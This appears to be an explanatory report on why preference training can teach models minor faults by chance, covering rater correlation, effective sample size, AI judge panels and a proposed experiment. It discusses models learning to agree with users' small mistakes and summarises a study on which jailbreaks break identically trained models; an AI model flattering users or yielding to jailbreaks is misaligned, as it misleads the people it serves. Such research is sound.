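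In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the starting model by fine-tuning eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers, using mixtures that ranged from all Republican to all Democratic majority opinions. They then trained each copy further on each of the same eleven mixtures. After DPO on an even mixture, every copy stayed close to where it had started, and the most partisan copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced. This agrees with the exact solution, in which an even split gives a reward gap of zero and leaves the model unchanged. But a second round of supervised fine-tuning could balance every copy with a mixture between 40 and 60 percent.

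A reward model can also inherit biases from the pretrained model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes reward models built on Llama and Gemma and trained on identical preference data. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama version scored words about freedom and achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and words about love and community lower. The gap narrowed with more data and had mostly gone after about 100,000 pairs, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after that much training. Because more data can reduce both the starting model's influence and the effect of chance, a behavior that fades as the dataset grows could have had either cause.

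### Why repeated runs can mislead

Training again with a new random seed can reveal chance in training but not in the labels, because every run learns from the same labels. The seed is the number that sets the order of the examples and the initial values of any new weights. If 300 votes happened to favor agreement, models trained with ten new seeds would probably all agree more often. This consistency would look like strong evidence of bias, even though all ten results came from the same chance imbalance in the votes.

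Resampling has a similar problem. In the bootstrap, a researcher builds many datasets, each by drawing 300 votes at random from the original 300, allowing repeats. The spread of the results is a good estimate of the sampling error, about 2.9 percentage points here, but the results center on the original vote. If 52 percent of the original votes favored agreement, about 76 percent of the resampled datasets would too, compared with 24 percent of newly collected ones.

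Recent studies show that results can depend on the random seed used in training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions five times per setting. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73 or 82 percent of a set of unsafe requests, depending on the seed and on luck in sampling its answers. *Why2Speak* (2026) estimated how much a model's behavior depended on its reasoning, and got +0.046 in one reinforcement learning run and −0.070 in another with the same reward. Each result was statistically significant on its own. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

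Reward models vary too. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on the same labels, on top of the same frozen language model, and the variance of their scores for the same response was between 3 and 14. Some of that variation may be harmless, because adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change which response scores higher. Published comparisons can hide such variation. For example, *RewardBench 2* (2025) gives detailed scores for the best reward model across seeds and settings for each combination of base model and training data.

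In the largest of these studies, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on each of 25 collections of text. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training and preference pairs, with the examples in a different order, and tested all 150 resulting models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The choice of pretraining text explained 49 percent of the variance in how often the models' safeguards failed, the pretraining run explained 32 percent, and the order of examples in later training explained 19 percent.

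The pretraining run had an even larger effect on which jailbreaks worked. Two models from the same run had nearly the same weaknesses (correlation 0.984). The correlation was lower for separate runs, at 0.811 when they used the same text and 0.779 when they used different text. Chance can therefore shape a starting model during pretraining as well as during fine-tuning.

None of these studies drew new preference labels, and none measured a behavior that raters only mildly disfavor. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests for misaligned behavior in 104 combinations of model and fine-tuning dataset, but it uses only one seed for each, so its error estimates leave out variation between runs. No one has yet measured how often a fresh set of labels would reverse a mild fault.

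### How biologists separated drift from selection

Biologists had the same difficulty, and one of their best solutions was to study replicate populations. In an experiment published in 1956, Peter Buri kept 107 populations of fruit flies, each with 16 parents per generation. Every population began with two variants of an eye-color gene, each at 50 percent. After 19 generations, one variant had taken over 28 populations and vanished from 30, while its average share across all 107 was still close to one half. Someone who saw only one of those 28 populations might have concluded that selection favored the variant.

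A second check is to compare populations of different sizes, because drift produces more variation among small populations. In a 1957 experiment, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky started replicate fly populations with different numbers of founders, and the populations with fewer founders ended up further apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*, Maxime Lamotte compared many wild populations of a land snail and also found more variation among the small ones.

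A single history is much harder to interpret. Ronald Fisher and E. B. Ford argued in 1947 that the share of a variant in a small population of scarlet tiger moths had swung too widely for drift to explain. Sewall Wright replied that they had no population counts for the years with the largest swings, when the population might have been smaller. He added that disproving drift would not prove selection.

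The long dispute over the neutral theory had a similar problem. At first, only drift seemed to explain why molecules changed at a roughly constant rate. Then supporters of selection modified their assumptions and could predict a constant rate too. Explanations of a single trained model's behavior can be adjusted just as easily. One person can suggest that raters secretly like the behavior, and another that the votes were less independent than they looked.

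The McDonald-Kreitman test avoids some of these problems by comparing DNA changes that alter a protein with silent changes in the same gene, which probably have little effect on fitness. If neither kind affects fitness, the ratio of protein-altering to silent changes should be the same for variants within a species as for fixed differences between species. In 1991, John McDonald and Martin Kreitman studied one gene in several fruit fly species. They counted 2 protein-altering and 42 silent variants within species, but 7 protein-altering and 17 silent fixed differences between species. The surplus of fixed protein changes suggests that selection had favored some of them.

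The test's main weakness is that slightly harmful variants hide some of the beneficial changes. These variants can circulate within a species for a while but seldom reach fixation, so they add more to the count of variation within species than to the count of differences between species. Researchers could still use a similar control in preference training by tracking a habit that raters don't care about alongside the one under study.

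### An experiment with fresh labels

The following design, which is original, uses the caption example and combines replicates, two sizes and a neutral control.

1. Write 72,000 pairs in which one response agrees with a user's small mistake and the other corrects it. In each pair, choose at random which response begins with "Here is" and which with "Here's". This is the control.
2. Divide the pairs at random into 40 small sets of 300 and 20 large sets of 3,000. Recruit a separate group of raters from the same pool for each set, and collect one vote per pair.
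3. Combine each set with the same 57,000 other preference pairs, none of which involves a user's mistake.
4. Train one starting model, which agrees with 5 percent of small mistakes, on each of the 60 datasets. Do this twice per dataset with different seeds, for 120 runs in all.
5. Test every trained model on the same 5,000 new prompts, which gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points for a rate near 5 percent.

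With a margin of 0.02 in either direction, the four views expect the following numbers of datasets to make agreement more common:

| View | 40 small sets | 20 large sets |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the labels | About 10 | 0 or 1 |
| Biased labels | About 30 | 19 or 20 |
| Noise that only slows learning | None | None |
| Starting model | None by much, all near 5 percent | None by much, all near 5 percent |

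These numbers assume that training reaches the exact solution and that the other 57,000 pairs don't affect agreement. If chance is responsible, the results should also vary less as the sets grow. With λ = 0.1, about two thirds of the small sets would produce models that agree with 0.7 to 7 percent of mistakes. For the large sets, the range would be 1.6 to 3.3 percent.

Before any training begins, the 72,000 votes together would measure the raters' margin to within about 0.2 percentage points (one standard error), which would settle whether they favor agreement. If the votes went against agreement but nearly all 60 datasets made it more common, something other than those votes would have to be the cause, perhaps the other pairs, as in the experiments by Blank and colleagues. The control should become more common in about 20 of the 40 small sets, give or take 3. A much more lopsided result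 would mean either that raters care about the control or that something besides the votes is affecting the model.

The two seeds separate chance in training from chance in the labels. If chance in the labels causes most of the variation, two runs trained on the same votes should end close together, and runs trained on different votes should end further apart. If runs on the same votes differ as much as runs on different votes, the labels are not the main source of variation.

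Two more experiments would test the other views more directly. The first would repeat the 120 runs with a model that starts at 30 percent, to show how much the starting point matters. A typical correct vote of 52 to 48 should bring that model down to about 16 percent, but under the starting-model view it should stay near 30. The second would reverse 40 percent of the labels in the small sets and would take 80 more runs. The number of sets that reward agreement should rise from about 10 to about 18 if chance matters, and stay at zero if noise only slows learning.

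Cheaper versions could answer part of the question. The MultiPref dataset has four separate annotations for each pair, and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) drew one at random for training. Training a separate model on each of the four would show how much the result depends on which annotations are used, though four sets are too few to estimate a 24 percent risk, and all four share the same prompts and responses. A developer could also replace the raters with a large reward model and draw its votes at random with a known margin. This would need no human labels and would show whether training passes sampling error on to the model, but it would not measure how small real raters' margins are.

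## How many independent judgments a dataset needs

Developers usually describe a preference dataset by its number of pairs, but it can contain much less evidence about any one behavior than that number suggests. Most pairs are not informative about the behavior, raters who share a vendor and instructions may vote alike, and some labels don't reflect a settled preference.

The effective sample size accounts for the information lost when votes are not independent. Like the effective population size in biology, it can be far smaller than the actual count.

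### Raters who vote alike

Suppose n raters belong to one cluster, such as a vendor's team, and each casts one vote. Each vote has variance σ², and any two votes in the cluster have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum has n terms for the single votes and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs of votes:

variance of the sum = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

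Independent votes would give σ²/n, so correlation inflates the variance by the factor in brackets, which statisticians call the Kish design effect. For N raters in equal clusters of n,

effective sample size = N / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this formula to preference training. They suggest that stressful working conditions may change what raters prefer, and that the preferences of raters who share those conditions may change together. In their illustration, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the number falls to about 25. Both correlations are assumptions, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured ρ among raters who label preference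 data.

Adding raters to the same k clusters barely increases the effective sample size, which approaches k/ρ as the clusters grow. In the illustration, that limit is 50, and doubling the workforce to 2,000 in the same five clusters raises the effective sample size only from 47.8 to 48.9. Dividing the original 1,000 raters into 50 clusters of 20 would raise it to 345.

A correlation of 0.1 is probably too high for a minor habit. When votes are nearly even, ρ is about four times the variance of the clusters' rejection rates, so 0.1 means the rates have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. In the caption example, one vendor's team might reject the wrong year 68 percent of the time and another's only 36 percent. A standard deviation of 5 points seems more believable and gives a ρ of 0.01. Even then, five vendors provide an effective sample of at most 500, but reducing the chance of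 a wrong majority to 5 percent at a margin of 0.02 takes about 1,700 independent votes, as calculated below.

Lee calculates how many votes are needed when all of them come from one cluster. Detecting a margin of 0.05 by Lee's strict standard takes 1,051 votes if they are independent. A correlation of 0.0001 between votes raises that to 1,174, and at 0.001 no number of votes is enough. Lee also looked for correlation between Chatbot Arena votes on the same prompt and found practically none, but few prompts recur there, and the check didn't cover votes cast by the same person.

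### Who casts the votes

Pairs labeled by the same rater also form a cluster, and some well-known datasets get much of their data from a few people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced HH-RLHF, reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80 percent of the data. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) put the whole HH-RLHF pool at about 115 people. Five contractors provided about half the data for *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answered questions by browsing the web.

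Newer datasets have more raters. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used about 1,000, five times as many as its predecessor, but all of them came through one vendor, Scale AI. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, recruited 3,603 people in five countries for Community Alignment, also through a single labeling platform. Kaufmann and colleagues provide the count for MultiPref.

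| Dataset | Raters | How the work was shared |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56 | Top 5 supplied about 50 percent |
| HH-RLHF | About 115 | Top 20 or so supplied about 80 percent |
| MultiPref | 227 | Four labels per pair, two of them from experts |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | One vendor |
| PRISM | Over 1,500 | Not given |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | One platform, median of 67 comparisons each |

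Uneven workloads reduce the effective number of raters, much as a population drifts faster when a few parents produce most of the young. If each rater casts many votes, the effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the raters' squared shares of the votes. If WebGPT's top five contractors contributed 10 percent each and the other 51 split the rest equally, the 56 contractors would count as about 18. The same calculation for HH-RLHF reduces 115 raters to about 31.

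Suppose a developer hires 20 raters to label equal shares of the pairs. Raters in general reject agreement with a small mistake by the usual average margin of 0.02, but their individual rejection rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which makes ρ 0.04. With 300 informative pairs, the effective sample size is 192, and the chance of a wrong majority rises from 24 to 29 percent. With 3,000 pairs, the effective size is only 431, and the chance is 20 percent instead of 1.4. The effective size can't exceed 20/0.04, or 500. More labels from these 20 people therefore can't bring the chance below 19 percent, because the developer may have hired people who favor agreement on average.

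*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) describes a real case of such a ceiling. Three people rated the emojis that various language models had chosen for 290 sentences. Differences between the raters accounted for 22.1 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between the models for only 0.7 percent. Leaving out one rater moved Claude 3 Haiku to first place, and leaving out another moved it to last. With three raters, the ratings could not reach the usual reliability threshold however many sentences were added, but with 27 raters they could reach it using the original 290. People rarely disagree this much about which answer to a factual question is better, so three raters would probably be more reliable on most preference data.

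### Panels of AI judges

Many developers replace human raters with language models, and often combine several to make the labels more reliable. But the models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges (five small open models with two prompts each) on pairs with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so by Kish's formula the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 92 percent of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

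Two other studies found similar losses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 combinations of model and prompt used to label e-commerce data were equivalent to about 2.6.

The studies differ on how to choose a more independent panel. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different companies were about as correlated as strong models from the same company (0.42 and 0.40). Combining strong models with weak ones helped more, and adding five small open models to six strong ones raised the effective number of independent judgments from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of this more diverse panel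 was right on 91.5 percent of pairs, compared with 93.3 percent for the three strong models from different companies.

These figures describe several judges voting on the same pair, so they don't directly give the effective size of a dataset with many pairs. Over thousands of pairs, the judges' shared mistakes would partly cancel if they concerned unrelated details, but a shared liking for a particular behavior would not, because it would affect every informative pair in the same direction. If a developer uses one AI judge for the whole dataset, all the labels belong to a single cluster.

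Averaging repeated judgments from the same judge reduces random variation, but not the judge's consistent mistakes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that differences between repeated calls on the same question accounted for 44.7 percent of the variance in one setup's scores.

### Labels without a settled preference

Low agreement between raters can come from weak preferences as well as careless work. If two careful raters vote independently on a pair with margin δ, they agree with probability 1/2 + 2δ². For the caption example that is 50.1 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers who collected HH-RLHF agreed with their crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time. Careful raters with a typical margin of 0.25 would produce that figure, and so would raters who all had the same clear preferences but mislabeled about a quarter of the pairs.

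Asking the same person twice is more revealing, because a settled preference should not change within a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. Ten people is a small sample, but choices between responses that differ only by a minor habit would mostly fall in the inconsistent group.

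Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two datasets where people rate content on a 100-point scale. They compared the same rater's scores for nearly identical items and counted a difference of 15 points or more as a conflict. They found conflicts in 19.9 percent of comparisons in PRISM and 35.7 percent in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. The PluriHarms prompts were less closely matched, though, and some differences may have been justified.

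They also examined 44 conflicts in PRISM where a rater gave different scores to the same response to the same prompt. They classed 57 percent of these as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater probably had no real opinion. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Because the 57 percent covers only conflicts, it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

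If people without an opinion vote at random, their votes have the same effect as label flips. When a share q of votes is random, the margin is multiplied by 1 − q, as it would be with a flip rate of q/2. For example, 40 percent random votes would shrink the margin as much as 20 percent flips.

But Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency in PluriHarms leaned in one direction, with the less consistent half of the raters scoring prompts as less harmful by 13.2 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it when hiring. The researchers didn't test whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

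*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that people's preferences between responses can be unsettled. Fifty people chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, Wu showed them the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91 percent of the time, and many praised features that only the rejected response had. This doesn't prove that their original choices were random, since by then they saw only one response and had no strong reason to suspect a trick. Still, their original choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1 percent of the time.

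Wu then trained reward models on HH-RLHF with 30 percent of the labels reversed. Reversing the labels on the clearest pairs left the learned preferences largely intact, but reversing those on the closest pairs nearly destroyed them. This is concerning because unsettled labels are probably most common on close pairs. However, Wu reversed every label in the closest group, and a consistent error like this is much harsher than random inconsistency.

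### The number of pairs required

A wrong majority has a 5 percent chance when the margin is 1.645 standard errors. Rearranging the earlier wrong-sign formula, with the margin reduced by random flips, gives the number of independent informative pairs:

m ≈ 0.68 / [(1 − 2ε)δ]²

For a margin of 0.02 and no flips, m is about 1,700. If 0.5 percent of pairs are informative, as in the earlier example, the whole dataset needs about 340,000 pairs. Flips multiply both counts by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

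| Flip rate | Multiplier | Informative pairs, δ = 0.05 | Informative pairs, δ = 0.02 | Informative pairs, δ = 0.005 | Whole dataset, δ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 270 | 1,700 | 27,000 | 340,000 |
| 20 percent | 2.8 | 750 | 4,700 | 75,000 | 940,000 |
| 30 percent | 6.3 | 1,700 | 11,000 | 170,000 | 2.1 million |
| 40 percent | 25 | 6,800 | 42,000 | 680,000 | 8.5 million |

These original estimates assume that the only evidence about the behavior comes from the pairs that involve it. They don't apply if the reward model pools those pairs with others, as in the earlier examples.

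Several public datasets are too small even if we ignore flipped labels and correlated raters. Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons. If 0.5 percent of them were informative about a habit with a margin of 0.02, the chance of a wrong majority would be about 9 percent. Under the same assumptions, the chance would be 17 percent for the roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons in the HH-RLHF paper and 39 percent for the 10,681 pairs in HelpSteer2.

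Correlation between votes by the same rater raises the requirement further. With the earlier ρ of 0.04, 1,000 raters would need to cast about 1,750 informative votes instead of 1,700, and 115 raters with equal workloads would need to cast about 3,900. Fewer than 68 raters could not meet the requirement however many votes they cast.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has the 60,000-pair dataset from before, with 300 informative pairs, a margin of 0.02 and a 20 percent flip rate. The chance of a wrong majority is 34 percent. The developer can pay for 3,000 more labels. The estimates below are this report's own and treat raters as independent.

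| Use of the 3,000 labels | Informative votes | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| More pairs of the ordinary kind | 315 | 34% |
| Second labels for 3,000 pairs picked at random | 315 | 34% |
| Ten more labels for each of the 300 informative pairs | 3,300 | 10% |
| New pairs built to differ on the behavior | 3,300 | 8% |

Adding ordinary pairs is inefficient because only one in 200 is informative. Repeat labels on informative pairs help much more. They help slightly less than new informative pairs because a pair's peculiarities affect every vote on it. (The table assumes that the true rejection rate varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 10 points.) With either repeat labels or new informative pairs, the developer has to suspect the behavior first to find the relevant pairs or write new ones.

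Zhang and colleagues tested whether building pairs from more varied responses helps models learn preferences about broad cultural values, such as traditional versus secular ones. When they sampled four responses to an everyday prompt in the usual way, a traditional response appeared 15 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they asked a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". They then trained models on each kind of data, using the same prompts and an AI judge that always favored one side. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to favor traditional values, the win rate against the original model was 50 percent with ordinary samples from one model, 53 percent with samples from 21 models and 82 percent with deliberately varied samples.

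The amount of data was about the same in all three cases, so the contrast within the pairs made the difference. The request for diverse values didn't name the values under study, which suggests that a developer may not need to anticipate every behavior exactly. But someone still has to decide what to vary for narrow habits, because the same request is unlikely to produce more answers that get the year of the Eiffel Tower wrong.

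Lee reached a related conclusion about dividing a budget between types of prompt. If the evidence is spread evenly over all types, no division does much better than sampling each in proportion. If a few types contain most of the evidence, it is better to use a little of the budget to find them and the rest to label them. A habit that matters in only 0.5 percent of pairs is clearly the second case. Lee also recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin. With 100 votes the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a pilot can show that a margin is small but can't distinguish 0.02 in favor from 0.02 against.

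Many developers pay for repeat labels on every pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five per pair, kept the three that agreed most and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. *HelpSteer2* also kept the three closest of up to five, and its filters removed about half of all annotations. This is a sensible way to catch accidents when one response is clearly better, but it can create false certainty when the preference is weak. If five people each voted for one of the two responses in the caption example and the developer kept the three votes that agreed most, those three would always be unanimous, and about 46 percent of the time they would favor the wrong year. The graded scale that *HelpSteer3-Preference* used would make the effect milder.

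Taking a majority on each pair also wastes information when preferences are weak. A majority verdict from five votes then carries about as much information as 3.5 single votes on separate informative pairs, and a verdict from three votes about as much as 2.25. Dropping close calls loses information too. The HH-RLHF researchers left out comparisons where the rater chose the weakest preference strength, which probably made the remaining labels more reliable but would also remove many votes on minor habits.

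Reducing label noise helps most when the existing labels are very noisy. Lowering the flip rate from 40 to 30 percent helps as much as quadrupling the data, while lowering it from 20 to 10 percent helps as much as having about 1.8 times the data. In the budget example, the second improvement would reduce the chance of a wrong majority from 34 to 29 percent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of better instructions or more careful raters.

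When raters overlook a serious fault, getting them to pay closer attention helps more than collecting more votes. Xing points out that fewer votes from attentive raters can be more informative than many hasty ones. If paying raters to spend twice as long also doubled their attention, the developer could afford half as many labels on the same budget, but each would be four times as informative. Extra time won't help much if the two responses are about equally good.

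Adding vendors helps only after the developer has enough informative votes. Suppose the standard deviation of rejection rates across vendors is 2 percentage points. With the original 300 votes, this variation raises the chance of a wrong majority by only about one percentage point, even if one vendor supplies every vote, because ordinary sampling error is much larger. With 3,300 votes, that chance would be 21 percent with one vendor and 12 percent with five, compared with 8 percent if vendors didn't differ.

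Finally, a developer can use more computation in training instead of collecting more labels. In the earlier example of replicator updates with a learning rate of 0.5, a behavior that had a disadvantage of 0.08 and started at a 50 percent share took over in 22 percent of runs. Doubling the group size or halving the learning rate would reduce that to 7 percent. Larger groups require more computation per update and a lower learning rate requires more updates, but neither change corrects a wrong majority in the labels.

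### Matching the remedy to the cause

Each cause calls for a different remedy, and the wrong remedy can be expensive as well as useless.

| Cause | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the labels | Pairs built to differ, repeat votes on informative pairs, fewer random errors | Larger groups, smaller learning rate |
| Raters who vote alike | More raters and vendors, with even workloads | More votes from the same people |
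| Luck in the sampled responses | Larger groups, smaller learning rate | More labels |
| Noise that slows learning | Fewer random errors, more updates if training stopped early | More passes over the same noisy labels |
| Starting model | Pairs built to differ, a weaker KL penalty, a different starting model | More pairs of the ordinary kind |
| Label bias | Different instructions, fact-checking, a penalty on the behavior | More of the same votes, larger groups, smaller learning rate |

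Collecting more labels doesn't correct label bias, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show. If a share f of the votes comes from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the probability of favoring a behavior by d, the overall preference shifts by f × d, regardless of how many raters there are or how correlated their votes are. If f is 20 percent and d is 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 points, enough to turn a 2-point margin against the behavior into a 1-point margin in its favor. Their proposal that stress shifts preferences in this way is still a hypothesis, and most of the evidence about stress comes from content moderation, but the arithmetic holds for any one-sided influence.

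Adding a new vendor reduces bias only if its raters don't share that bias. The HH-RLHF researchers told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. They had little reason to click on the links, and raters at another company who didn't check them would probably make the same mistake. A program that tests each link would catch the broken ones without more votes.
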